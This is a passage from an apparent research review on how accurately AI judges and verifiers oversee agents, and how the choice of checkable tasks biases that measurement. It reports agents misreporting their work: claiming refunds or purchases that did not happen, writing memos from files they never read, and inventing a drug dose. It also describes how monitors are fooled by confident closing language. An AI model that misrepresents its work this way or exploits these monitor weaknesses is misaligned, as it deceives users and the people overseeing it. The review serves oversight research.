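Suppose a critic raises an overseer's accuracy on crisp tasks from 80% to 90% but lowers it on fuzzy tasks from 70% to 55%. Testing on crisp tasks alone would show a ten-point gain, but if half of the real work is fuzzy, overall accuracy would fall from 75% to 72.5%. The gain can carry over only if whatever makes the critic work on crisp tasks is also available on fuzzy ones.

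*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) provides the best evidence on this mechanism. A strong model solved programming problems and visual puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether each solution was correct. The strong model argued for its own answer in both conditions, and in one of them a critic that could agree or disagree also took part. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. It had no effect in the other two.

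Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarizing them. In a programming problem, the critic can name an input for which the code gives the wrong output, and the judge can work through that input. A critic who says that an experiment doesn't measure honesty gives the judge much less to check. The judge may then have to decide whom to believe, which resembles what happened in the pairs of models where the critic had no effect. This is a guess, and Elasky and colleagues say that transfer to fuzzy tasks is untested. Five pairs are also too few to establish the two conditions firmly.

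Bowkis and colleagues raise a related problem for methods that break a hard judgment into smaller parts. These methods usually assume that a person can judge each part correctly, but some parts of a fuzzy task will be fuzzy themselves. They can still help if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but it is not yet known whether that is true.

Gains in accuracy don't always carry over from one checkable task to another, or from one overseer to another. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports that using a stronger model as the verifier helped detect errors on trivia questions but made no clear difference on multiple-choice exams or school mathematics. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate made human judges more accurate, but results for weaker AI judges ranged from significant improvements to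 declines.

### Missed failures and false alarms

An overseer's overall accuracy combines two kinds of error with very different consequences. Missing a failure lets bad work through, while a false alarm wastes a good run or someone's time. Suppose half of the runs on fuzzy tasks are bad and the overseer is right 65% of the time. It could miss 60% of the failures and reject 10% of the good runs, which would be dangerous in a safety monitor. It could also miss 10% of the failures and reject 60% of the good runs, which would make the monitor wasteful and annoying.

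The bounds also look worse for missed failures, because fuzzy tasks affect the catch rate in proportion to their share of the failures, which may be larger than their share of the tasks. If half of the tasks are fuzzy, and the agent fails on 20% of checkable tasks and 40% of fuzzy ones, two thirds of all failures are on fuzzy tasks. An overseer that catches 90% of failures on checkable tasks could then catch from 30% to 97% of all failures. If the collection has no fuzzy tasks, the agent's failure rate on them is unknown, so even this range requires a guess.

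An oversight method can affect the two errors differently. In the three pairs of models where the critic helped, Elasky and colleagues found that the share of wrong answers judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of correct answers they rejected stayed roughly the same. That is a good result for crisp tasks, where a critic struggles to find a convincing fault in a correct answer. On a fuzzy task, a capable critic can nearly always find an objection, so judges might reject more correct answers.

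Verdicts on fuzzy tasks may also depend on how strict the overseer is told to be. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) scores judges of open-ended work separately on positively and negatively labeled cases. It also collects each verdict under conservative, neutral and permissive instructions and reports how often the verdict stays the same. A judge whose verdicts change with the instructions doesn't really have a single accuracy on those tasks.

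### What a report on an overseer should state

Under STARD, medicine's reporting guideline for studies of diagnostic tests, researchers should describe their patients in detail, including how severe their disease was, and report how accuracy varies between subgroups. Researchers reporting on an overseer could do the equivalent with little extra work.

It should include the pipeline's discard log, with the number of tasks each stage dropped or rewrote and the reasons. It should also include the original wording of rewritten tasks and the prompt used to generate the tasks.

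A report should give results separately for each kind of task, including the number of runs, the rate of missed failures and the rate of false alarms. If programs labeled the crisp runs and experts labeled the fuzzy ones, a combined score would mix two standards, as the elbow study did. Readers also need to know how often the experts agreed with each other. If there were no fuzzy tasks, the report should state that as plainly as *Ignorance or Incompetence?* does.

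Finally, the report should name the work that the overseer is meant for, estimate how much of it is fuzzy, and give the bounds that follow. Any narrower range should come with the assumption that produced it. An invented example shows how short this could be:

"The pipeline proposed 1,200 tasks. It dropped 200 and rewrote 300 because code could not verify them, so the remaining 1,000 are all checkable. On these tasks, the overseer missed 12% of failures and rejected 8% of good runs, for an accuracy of 90%. We tested no fuzzy tasks. We estimate that 20% to 50% of the intended office work is fuzzy, so overall accuracy on that work could be from 45% to 95%."

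## How accurate have overseers of agents proved to be, and on which tasks?

Most measurements of overseers come from tasks that a program can already check, so they mainly estimate a, the overseer's accuracy on checkable tasks. The results range from chance to nearly 90%, depending on the overseer, the agent and who set the reference label. A few studies also allow a comparison of one overseer's accuracy on more and less definite questions. Some of these comparisons show a large drop in accuracy and others show none. A good estimate of a − b would need crisp tasks matched with fuzzy ones that several experts have labeled, and none of these comparisons has that.

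### Judges and rules on web tasks

*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 runs by web agents on 351 tasks, such as buying a product from a mock shop or updating records on a platform for IT departments. Six experts labeled the runs from the screenshots, the actions and the agent's reasoning, and could open the website when the screenshots weren't enough. A second annotator relabeled one agent's runs on one benchmark and agreed with the original labels about success 89.3% of the time.

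The tasks come from five existing benchmarks, each with its own rules for deciding success, so every task is checkable, at least in principle. But people set the labels, so the study could test both the rules and the model judges.

None of the 12 judges had a precision above 70%, so experts considered at least 30% of the runs each one passed to be failures. The most precise judge, built on GPT-4o, reached 69.8% and passed 83.1% of the successful runs. The official rules had a precision of 83.8% but passed only 55.9% of the successful runs, often rejecting a right answer for its wording. For example, an agent that named Acadia National Park in a full sentence failed because the rule accepted only the name.

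By these figures, the GPT-4o judge and the rules make about the same number of errors, but of different kinds. For every 100 runs that the experts judged successful, the judge rejects 17 and also passes 36 bad runs, for a total of 53 errors. The rules reject 44 and pass 11 bad runs, for a total of 55. If 30% of all runs were successful, both would be right about 84% of the time, compared with 70% for a grader that rejected everything. The rules are still the better choice for someone who mainly wants to stop bad work, because they pass less than a third as many bad runs.

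Rule-based checks and expert reviewers can rank agents differently. On the WebArena benchmark, an agent built on Qwen2.5-VL had a higher success rate than one built on GPT-4o under the rule-based checks, at 29.5% to 25.6%. Experts judged the GPT-4o agent more successful, at 42.3% to 33.3%.

Which grader is more precise also depends on the tasks. On AssistantBench, where agents have to search the open web, the rules had a precision of 25% and the best judge had 87.5%. Both figures come from few runs, because the benchmark contributed only 33 tasks.

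Many of the judges' errors came from believing the agent. In one run, an agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. In another, the user had asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent stopped after finding the right box, but the judge credited it with a purchase. Agents that overstate their work can therefore mislead overseers even on crisp tasks like these, where nobody would dispute the right verdict.

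### A judge that passes few bad runs

The judges in that study ran on models from 2024 and early 2025. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* describes a later judge, the Universal Verifier, and CUAVerifierBench, a collection of labeled runs for testing it. The Universal Verifier first writes a rubric from the task alone. It then picks the most relevant screenshots from the run for each criterion and uses them to score that criterion.

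The annotators decided whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. This is a looser standard than a rule about a web page's contents, and tasks were eligible even without a programmatic verifier. One task in the paper is to find the best men's face wash according to *GQ* or *Men's Health* and buy it on Amazon. All the runs came from one small agent, Fara-7B, so the results may not hold for agents whose failures are harder to spot.

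In-house experts labeled 140 of the runs, and outside annotators labeled another 106. The table gives each judge's error rates on both sets. WebVoyager's judge and WebJudge are older designs. The researchers also ran both on GPT-5.2, the model that the Universal Verifier uses.

| Judge | Bad runs passed (in-house / outside) | Good runs failed (in-house / outside) |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
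| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-5.2 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |

The Universal Verifier passes far fewer unsuccessful runs than the older judges, and its newer model explains only part of the difference. The verifier still rejects almost a third of the successful runs. The outside set is the fairer test because the designer tuned the verifier on the in-house set. But judging from the published percentages, only about 17 of the 106 outside runs were successful, so a grader that rejected every run would have been right 84% of the time, compared with 88% for the Universal Verifier.

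The paper also claims that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. On the outside runs, the verifier's Cohen's kappa with the human labels is 0.58, and the annotators' kappa with each other is between 0.53 and 0.57. However, the annotators judged each run twice, and the claim holds only for the judgments they made after seeing the verifier's verdict and reasons. Their kappa with the verifier was 0.39 before they saw these and 0.63 afterwards, while their kappa with each other was 0.57 before and 0.53 afterwards.

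After reading the verifier's reasons, annotators changed 34 verdicts on whether the agent had succeeded, 31 of them from success to failure. Many of these changes were probably corrections. One annotator described giving credit to an agent that had found a list of neighborhood maps but never passed it on to the user. Still, labels revised after reading an overseer's argument are no longer independent of that overseer. If the argument was persuasive but wrong, the revised label would count the overseer's mistake as a correct verdict.

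### A program and a judge with the same checklist

Wei and colleagues had people judge 120 OpenComputer runs. The verifier judged 113 of them correctly (94%) and the model judge 95 (79%). The two were closer on individual checklist items, at 97.3% and 92.2%. The gap was larger for whole runs because one wrong item can change a run's verdict.

Wei and colleagues don't say how they chose the 120 tasks they sampled. They also used the repaired verifier. Without the repairs, its lead over the judge would have been about 6 points instead of 15.

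The judge had less evidence than the verifier, which could open the files and databases. The judge read the agent's reasoning and actions to find the steps that seemed relevant, then looked at screenshots from those steps and could request more. In a program like Blender or in a terminal window, the decisive evidence may have scrolled off the screen. A judge with access to the files might have done considerably better.

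The comparison also covered only tasks that code can check, because the 17 tasks that needed visual judgment had already been removed. Restoring them would hardly have changed the outcome, since a sample of 120 would have contained about two. The goals that never reached the last check matter more. If the judge kept its 79% accuracy on uncheckable tasks and the verifier were only 50% accurate on them, the judge would be more accurate overall when such tasks made up more than about a third of the work. Nobody knows whether the judge would keep its accuracy, and the 120 runs provide no evidence either way.

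Gaia2, a benchmark that Meta Superintelligence Labs introduced in *ARE* (2025), has 1,120 scenarios set on a simulated phone with email, messages and a calendar. For each scenario, annotators recorded the correct "write" actions, those that change something, such as sending an email. The verifier compares the agent's write actions with the recorded ones. Code checks some types of detail for an exact match, and a model judge decides whether others are equivalent. The wording of a message can therefore vary, but someone still has to specify the right actions in advance, so a scenario with several defensible courses of action would be hard to include.

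### When the request leaves the amount open

Requests to edit a picture usually describe a look, and the editor has to decide how far to go. *GoldiBench* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) used two language models to classify posts from online communities where people ask for edits. Of the 211 requests on a Photoshop forum, 99% named no tool, and none of the 38 requests on a forum for raw photographs named one. Benchmark tasks are often much more explicit. In PSBench, a collection of Photoshop tasks, 57% of the easy tasks give both the tool and its settings, so the instruction contains the answer. This is true of 12% of the medium tasks and none of the hard ones.

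Agents do much better when the instruction is explicit. Across 94 published agents, the average success rate in the image editor GIMP was 85% on tasks such as changing a program setting, and 39% on edits whose instructions named no tool. This comparison covers at most 17 tasks, and the two kinds of task differ in other ways too.

Yang and colleagues therefore built 500 tasks that each exist in three versions. A language model writes a sequence of edits with exact settings, and the software applies them to a starting image S to produce a target image T. In the explicit version, the agent receives the tools and settings. In the second version it receives the target and the names of the tools, and in the third only the target. A program then compares the agent's result R with the target:

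closeness = 1 − ΔE(R, T) / ΔE(S, T),

where ΔE is a standard measure of color difference. An exact match scores 1 and an unchanged image scores 0. To pass, a result needs a closeness of at least 0.75 and a ΔE from the target of at most 4.

This is a clever way to make a question of degree checkable, because the target defines how much is enough, even though the agent has to judge the amount by eye. Only 619 of 7,093 candidates passed the pipeline's checks, one of which required that edits at half or one and a half times the right strength fail.

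When writing their edits as code, the two strongest agents, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, passed every explicit task. Given the target and the tools, GPT-6.1 Sol passed 19% of tasks and Opus 5.5 passed 13%. Given only the target, they passed 13% and 7%. Results were similar when the agents used the mouse and keyboard, except that GPT-6.1 Sol did somewhat better when given the target and the tools, passing 33%.

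An overseer that accepted every run by GPT-6.1 Sol would be 100% accurate on the explicit tasks and 19% accurate on the same tasks without the settings, even though its judgment would be equally worthless on both. A collection of explicit tasks may contain too few failures to show that an overseer can't detect them.

The agents were also poor overseers of their own work. They could render the image up to four times and revise their edits, but on the second version of the tasks they stopped after the first render in at least 99.8% of runs. When Yang and colleagues required all four renders, GPT-6.1 Sol's pass rate rose from 19% to 50% and Opus 5.5's from 13% to 30%. The agents could therefore correct many of their errors when they had to look again.

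### Giving a judge deliberately wrong results

Yang and colleagues tested the model judge that PSBench uses for scoring. They took 60 PSBench tasks, made wrong versions of the reference results by applying the edits at half or triple strength, and ran the judge's prompt on five open-weight models. The judges passed 84% of the correct results, but also 55% of the half-strength versions and 58% of the triple-strength ones. A simple cutoff on color difference passed 18% of the half-strength versions and 5% of the triple-strength ones. In one task that only required flipping an image vertically, 13 of 15 judgments passed the triple-strength version even though its colors were ruined.

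PSBench doesn't give its judge the reference result. When Yang and colleagues gave it to two of the models, the share of wrong-strength edits they passed fell to about 20% overall. One model still passed around 35%, while the other passed only around 7%.

They repeated the test on 56 tasks in the photo editor darktable, posing each task once with exact settings and once as a client might describe it. This is close to a direct test of the argument about checkability bias, because only the instruction changes while the judge, the images and the wrong edits stay the same. The last column of the table gives the accuracy each judge would have on an even mix of correct and half-strength edits. The PSBench rows pool all five judges and use different tasks for the explicit and vague instructions.

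| Judge and task set | Instruction | Correct edits passed | Half-strength edits passed | Accuracy on an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3, darktable | Explicit | 98% | 98% | 50% |
| GLM-5.3, darktable | Vague | 92% | 82% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5, darktable | Explicit | 88% | 59% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.5, darktable | Vague | 92% | 65% | 63.5% |
| Five judges, PSBench | Explicit | 82% | 45% | 68.5% |
| Five judges, PSBench | Vague | 86% | 64% | 61% |

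On the darktable tasks, vague instructions made little difference to accuracy. GLM-5.3 did slightly better with them and Qwen3.5 slightly worse. GLM-5.3 was no better than chance even when the instruction gave the exact settings, so specifying a task precisely didn't make its result easy to judge from a picture. The 7.5-point drop on PSBench could be due to the vaguer wording or to differences between the tasks.

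The vague tasks also aren't fully fuzzy, because the label still comes from the hidden settings. A client who asked for a warmer photograph might have been happy with half the intended warmth, but a judge that passed such an edit would be marked wrong for failing to guess a target that the request didn't contain.

Yang and colleagues had a person compare 913 edits with their targets to see how well the hidden settings match a person's judgment. The rater accepted 80% of the edits that reproduced the target exactly and 38% of all edits. Opus 5.5 agreed with the rater 72% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 75%, about the same as the color-difference program (73%). GLM-5.3 agreed 57% of the time, less than the 62% it would have reached by rejecting every edit.

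Agreement with the human rater depended heavily on how clear the case was. On runs that weren't borderline, it was 81% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 78% for Opus 5.5. On borderline runs of the same tasks, where the edit was a quarter too weak or too strong, neither the program nor any judge exceeded 58%, a drop of at least 20 points for the better judges. Part of that drop may come from the rater's inconsistency, since there was only one rater, who isn't a professional colorist. Measuring agreement between several raters would show how much of the drop a better overseer could avoid.

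### The same judge, a less definite question

Another way to make the comparison is to ask the overseer a less definite question about the same run. Lù and colleagues asked their experts and judges whether each agent had taken unnecessary actions that could lead to unintended side effects. The official rules cover only whether the task succeeded, and what counts as unnecessary is partly a matter of opinion.

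GPT-4o mini, a small judge working from the text of the web pages, recognized 86% of the successful runs, and 61.5% of the runs it judged successful were. It also flagged 71% of the runs with side effects, but only 7.2% of the runs it flagged had any. The published percentages imply that about 72 of the 1,106 test runs (6.5%) had side effects, so flagging runs at random would have been almost as precise. The judge's verdicts on side effects were therefore close to worthless, although it was moderately good at recognizing success in the same runs.

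This is the largest drop in any of these comparisons, and it concerns a kind of failure that matters for safety, but the result is for one weak and now outdated model. The experts may also have disagreed more about side effects than about success, which would lower any judge's score. A judge can also miss side effects for reasons unrelated to fuzziness, such as when the evidence was on a page it didn't see.

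CUAVerifierBench offers a similar comparison with a stronger judge. Its annotators judged both whether the agent succeeded and how well it carried out the work given the obstacles it met, which is called process. An agent that found the right product but couldn't get past a login page could get full marks for process and still fail the task. Before seeing the verifier's output, the outside annotators agreed with each other less on process (kappa between 0.36 and 0.45) than on success (0.57).

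On those 106 runs, the Universal Verifier's accuracy was 88% for success and 78% for process. On the 140 in-house runs it was 81% for both. The older judges were more accurate for process than for success on the outside runs. WebJudge with its original model, for example, scored 68% for process and 64% for success. But WebJudge gives only one verdict per run, which the researchers compared with both labels, so its higher score for process doesn't show that it could assess process. More of the runs earned a good mark for process than for success, which raises a lenient judge's accuracy for process.

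The less definite question may have caused the Universal Verifier's 10-point loss on the outside runs. But the annotators also agreed with each other less, so some of the loss probably reflects disagreement about the labels. The in-house result suggests that clear guidelines and expert annotators might remove most of the loss, though the designer had also tuned the verifier on the in-house runs.

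### Debate and consultancy

Researchers have tested debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers before a judge, on several kinds of question. They often compare it with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. The experimenter usually assigns that answer, which is correct half of the time. In open consultancy, the model chooses which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use AI systems.

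Kenton and colleagues (2024) broadly compared these methods, using weak language models as judges. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues review that work in *Confirmation bias* (2025) and note that even open consultancy was hard to beat reliably. They found the same in their own experiments with people.

In their first study, 192 participants answered hard questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right on 75% of them. They knew it was usually right. Half of them read its arguments for both possible answers before talking to it freely. Reading the arguments gave no overall advantage, although it improved accuracy on the questions where the model was wrong. The overall score is a poor measure of oversight here too, because a participant who always deferred to the model would have been 75% accurate without catching any of its errors.

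The second study let participants check the model's long answers through online research. They became more confident in the answers afterwards, even when the answers were wrong. This is a reason to be wary of the revised labels in CUAVerifierBench, because the annotators had read the verifier's reasons. The two situations differ in many ways, however.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed the 2022 sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues and found that, on the exam questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly. Participants may have answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise accepted the assistant's answer. On a mixed exam, that strategy would score higher than either the person or the model alone, even if nobody assessed the model's reasoning. It would fail on tasks where the overseer knows less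 than the model about everything. The reanalysis doesn't prove that participants used this strategy, because they may also have asked more questions when an item was hard.

Later experiments, such as the one by Elasky and colleagues, have mostly tested when debate helps. Whether it helps varies even among tasks with definite answers, and none of these results gives an estimate of b.

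## Can a task be checkable for the experimenter and still hard for the overseer?

An experimenter might reply that an oversight study needs runs that the overseer finds hard to judge, and that these don't require fuzzy tasks. The overseer doesn't see the verifier, the hidden state of the application or the answer, so a task that its creator can easily check can still be hard for the overseer to judge, like the spreadsheet with two words in one cell. If so, pipelines can keep producing checkable tasks, as long as the experimenter hides enough from the overseer.

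Agents produce such runs on their own. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 customer-service runs from tau2-bench, a benchmark that compares the final state of a database with the state the task calls for. Of the 1,730 failed runs, 616 were false successes, in which the agent claimed to have done something it hadn't. For example, an airline agent might report a refund of $686 when the database contains no refund.

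Five language models then judged a sample of these runs. Advani scored them by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a random false success as more likely to be a failure than a random true success. Chance is 0.5, and the best result was 0.64. When the judges also had the benchmark's full task specification, which the agent never had, no judge scored above 0.63. The judges are no longer current models, but they had trouble detecting failures that were clear from the database.

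Advani reports an even lower score of 0.54 on a second benchmark, AppWorld. This is weak evidence because it compares false successes with failures that the agent admitted. Every run in both groups failed, so a judge that recognized every failure could also score about 0.5.

### Making tasks that only the maker can check

One way to make a task checkable for the experimenter but hard for the overseer is to build it from easy steps. In *AgentSynth* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposes a desktop task that takes a few clicks, an agent carries it out, and a model judge checks the screenshots. Another model then proposes a simple next task based on the resulting desktop, and this continues for up to six rounds. If the agent only partly succeeds, the pipeline rewrites the task description to match what the agent did. Finally, a model condenses the rounds into one instruction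 that omits the individual steps. The pipeline has a record of one way to reach the goal, but a new agent gets only the condensed instruction. Success rates fell from 18% on tasks with one round to 4% on tasks with six.

The pipeline's record isn't fully reliable. The model judge agreed with people on 88 of 100 sampled runs. Xie and colleagues also altered successful runs so that they narrowly missed the goal, for instance by saving a file under a slightly wrong name, and the judge accepted 12% of these. Errors accumulate along a chain, so if 5% of accepted steps were wrong, independently of each other, only 0.95⁶ ≈ 74% of six-step chains would be entirely right.

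Chaining also makes a task harder to do, but not necessarily harder to judge. From the easiest level to the hardest, the agents' success rate fell by more than three quarters, but the model judge's agreement with people declined only mildly.

*TaskCraft* (Shi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) builds questions backwards from their answers. A model picks a fact from a document and writes a question that the fact answers, such as who directed *Interstellar*. The pipeline then replaces the title with a description that someone has to look up first. The question becomes who directed the science fiction film released on November 7, 2014, and the answer is still Christopher Nolan. Each extension adds to the searches needed to answer the question but keeps the answer the same. An overseer who has only the question and the agent's answer must retrace the chain of searches.

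The method works only if every description picks out one thing. People checked 60 of the basic questions and found that 95% were accurate but only 83% had a single answer. The *Interstellar* question may have two, because Disney's *Big Hero 6* opened in American cinemas on the same day. An overseer who accepted the other film's directors would lose a point unfairly. To save time, the pipeline has language models check the extensions without having an agent attempt the longer questions. People judged 82% of 48 sampled extensions valid.

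Hidden application state usually gives more reliable labels. The verifier reads a database or file that the overseer can't open, as in tau2-bench and OpenComputer, so the labels don't depend on a chain of earlier judgments.

### Planting one fault in a good run

An experimenter can also take a good run and add a fault at a known point. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) does this with a simulated support desk that handles refunds. A script that always follows the desk's written procedure produces the good runs. It verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks eligibility, pays or escalates, and replies. Software then makes one edit and replays the run, so every later observation comes from the environment. The resulting 400 trajectories include 100 clean ones and 50 for each of six faults.

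Mohammadi tested five judges. The first was a program with eight rules. The second was a 14-billion-parameter language model given only the customer's request and the final reply. The third, the step judge, was the same model given the whole run and told to check each step. The fourth was a smaller model with the step judge's instructions, and the fifth was a majority vote over three attempts by the step judge.

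A judge that flags many faulty runs may simply flag many runs. Mohammadi therefore compares each faulty run with the clean run it came from:

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged.

| Planted fault | Reply changes? | Rule program flags | Reply-only judge flags | Reply-only judge's Δ | Step judge flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | No | 0% | 34% | 0 | 100% |
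| Requests the policy for an invented product | No | 100% | 34% | 0 | 100% |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | No | 100% | 74% | 0 | 100% |
| Refunds an unauthorized amount | No | 100% | 76% | 0 | 100% |
| Stops before acting | Yes | 100% | 100% | +0.66 | 96% |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 0% | 50% | +0.16 | 18% |

The program catches every fault of four types and none of the other two. It misses redundant lookups because no rule requires the steps to come in a particular order, and it misses faults in the text of the reply because no rule checks that text. Mohammadi later wrote a rule that requires the script's exact order. It caught all 50 redundant lookups and raised no false alarms on clean runs. But when a real model worked the desk, the rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the original program had passed, often because the agent had escalated twice, so even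 here a stricter check penalized agents for departing from one particular solution.

The reply-only judge can't detect the four faults that leave the reply unchanged, because it receives the same text with and without the fault. These faults include a refund paid without the required check and a refund larger than the reply states. The judge still flagged 34% to 76% of these runs, depending on the fault, but it flagged their clean originals just as often. When Mohammadi repeated the test on a newer version of the software that runs the model, the range fell to 20% to 26%. Without the clean originals for comparison, either range would have looked like partial success. The smaller model caught 99% of the faults, but it did so by flagging 397 of the 400 runs.

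The step judge flagged all 200 of the faults that leave the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs. It did badly on invented promises, although it had all the evidence it needed. It caught all eight replies that promised a voucher, but only one of the 42 that made one of the other three promises. One altered reply ends by telling the customer that the agent has also canceled a linked subscription, which appears nowhere in the run. The judge went through all six steps and marked the run correct.

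### Does the selection return at the level of faults?

To plant a fault, someone has to know that the edit makes the run worse. Mohammadi can be certain about the missing eligibility check because a written procedure requires it, but nobody could be as certain about a slightly tactless reply to an upset customer. A collection of planted faults may therefore select for definite faults, just as a pipeline selects for checkable tasks.

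The earlier bounds on accuracy also apply to the catch rate. If 40% of real failures are of kinds that someone can plant, and the overseer catches 90% of those, its overall catch rate could be from 36% to 96%.

Comparing pairs loosens this restriction somewhat, because the label only has to record which version is better. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) had a language model damage one step or passage in research agents' work. Some of the damage was fairly vague, such as shallower reflection or incomplete coverage. Judges then scored each version separately and were counted as right if they scored the original higher. The best results were 46% for faults in reasoning, 55% for faults in tool use and 48% for faults in reports. Ties counted as errors, so these figures aren't comparable with the 50% expected from a coin toss.

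Even so, two annotators had to confirm that each damaged version contained the intended fault and that the original didn't. They agreed well (kappa 0.86). A fault they couldn't agree on would probably have been dropped, so the selection for checkable faults is weaker here but still present.

Planted faults can also be easier to spot than the ones agents commit. Mohammadi ran a 14B model on the support desk for 60 episodes, and the rule program and outcome check found faults in 13, all of which were early stops. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of the 13, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops in the same round of tests. The planted stops end with a message that the agent is looking into the matter, whereas in the seven cases the judge missed, the agent had looked up the order and then stopped, but wrote as if it had resolved the request. The difference in detection rates is large,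 though 13 episodes are few and the same model was both agent and judge.

### Missing evidence and unclear standards

An experimenter can give the overseer the hidden material and measure again to find out whether a run is hard to judge because evidence is missing or because the standard is unclear. In Mohammadi's tests, a model that could not detect 200 of the faults caught all of them once it was shown the steps and told to check them. An experiment that withholds the steps mostly measures the effect of withholding them, and a company could remove that difficulty by giving its overseers the logs.

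The judge's instructions and the length of what it judges also matter. When Mohammadi showed the judge every step but asked only about the reply, its Δ on those faults was 0.69 instead of 1. In *Time to REFLECT*, GPT-5.4's accuracy on faults in the research process rose from 37% to 56% when it judged individual steps instead of the whole run, so part of the difficulty was finding where in the run to look.

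Some errors remain even when the overseer has the evidence and a clear standard, as with the invented promises. Advani's judges had the trajectory and, in one condition, the full specification. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on new tasks from the same benchmark, so the runs contained usable signs of failure. Advani found that the judges trusted confident closing language instead.

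I expect this weakness to carry over to fuzzy tasks, which makes it the best argument for using crisp ones. A judge that accepts a confident agent's claim about a refund will probably accept a confident agent's claim about what an experiment shows. The fix is less likely to carry over, because learning to check the log for a refund helps only when there is a record to check.

### Fifteen yes-or-no questions about deception

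Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, report over 90% accuracy in detecting deception, even when a 7-billion-parameter model judges agents ten times its size. Their method doesn't ask the model for an overall verdict. It asks 15 yes-or-no questions about the run, and formal verification software combines the answers. One of the five rules for calling a run deceptive is

tool failed ∧ answer is substantive ∧ ¬(agent disclosed a problem).

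In one run, the agent had to read an internal briefing on media ethics and summarize its three most contentious dilemmas. The file reader crashed, but the agent still wrote a fluent memo about three dilemmas. An ordinary model judge rated the run honest, but the answers to three questions show that it wasn't.

The other rules cover a file on the wrong subject, a file without the requested data, a missing document that the agent pretends to have, and an agent that admits trouble but then makes something up. Nearly all such cases can be settled factually, because they depend on what the log contains and what the agent told the user. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), the source of the benchmark, describes a run in which the log reads "Dose found: None" but the agent then names a specific dose of the drug Xarelto. *AgentDecept* (2026) similarly compares an agent's report with the time-ordered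 record of its tool calls, and treats admitted failures separately.

Zhou and colleagues set the labels in a way that favors their method. They broke the tools on purpose and expected a run to be deceptive if the agent gave a substantive answer without disclosing the problem, which is almost exactly the rule above. The formal software may also contribute less than it seems to, because time to think and clear instructions might account for much of the improvement. As an ordinary judge, Claude Opus 4.5 was right on 61% to 71% of runs, depending on the agent, but it agreed with 98.2% of the labels in a sample that Zhou and colleagues had it validate with extended thinking.

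FormalJudge's accuracy was between 64% and 84% on two other benchmarks, where the task was to judge whether an agent had behaved safely or respected a user's constraints. Frontier models provided the reference labels. The lower scores are consistent with the method working best on questions that facts can settle, but noisy labels could also explain them.

The media-ethics memo partly supports the experimenter's reply. Choosing the most contentious dilemmas takes judgment, but whether the agent read the briefing is a factual question, so an overseer of fuzzy work can catch some serious failures by checking facts alone. However, the 15 questions wouldn't catch an agent that read the briefing and then chose dilemmas badly or slanted the memo.

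### A literature summary with a planted misreading

Suppose an agent has to summarize ten studies of a reading program and say whether schools should adopt it. In one large study, pupils who finished every session improved, but the pupils offered the program did no better overall than a control group. The experimenter takes a summary that reports this correctly and edits it to say the program raised scores. The experimenter also has to make the conclusion more favorable, or overseers could spot the contradiction without opening the study.

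Two experts check both versions of the summary against the ten studies without knowing which version is which. Each overseer then gets one version, the studies and a time limit, and must either accept the summary or name its worst error.

If overseers reject 70 of the edited summaries and 30 of the originals across 100 such pairs, the apparent catch rate is 70%, but Δ is only 0.40. If 45 of the 70 rejections name the planted misreading, overseers demonstrably found it in 45% of the pairs.

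The 30 rejections of originals aren't necessarily false alarms, because the experts confirmed only that the originals lack this misreading. An overseer may have rejected one for a real weakness. *Time to REFLECT* likewise doesn't assume that its original runs are free of other errors. The label establishes that one version is worse than the other, so the experiment can measure how overseers respond to the misreading but not their overall accuracy on summaries.

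The experimenter could still find out whether overseers check claims against sources, how much worse they do with abstracts alone, and whether a critic helps. If most overseers found the error after someone pointed them to the right study, the hard part would be finding that study.

The results wouldn't show whether overseers would notice that the agent had picked the wrong ten studies, or that all ten relied on the same poor reading test. Bowkis and colleagues worry about errors of the second kind in safety research. The experimenter could try to plant an error of judgment instead, for example by giving the smallest study as much weight as the largest. But no passage in the studies would settle how much weight each deserves, so the experimenter would have to ask several experts which version was better and report how many preferred the original.

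## Can graders other than programs bring fuzzy tasks back in?

Some newer pipelines keep tasks that code alone can't grade. A program checks what it can, and a language model scores each remaining rubric criterion separately. This could bring fuzzy tasks back into the collection, but the labels also have to be good enough to use for scoring an overseer.

### A program and a model grade the same task

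*Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* (2026) describes WorkForge, a pipeline from Tencent and Fudan University that produced 16,665 tasks in 40 domains. Professionals first describe a workflow from their job, such as how a teacher compares pupils' answers with a standard and explains common errors. An agent then searches online for real files that suit the workflow, and software extracts facts from them. A model uses these facts to write the task, a hidden solution plan and the grading criteria.

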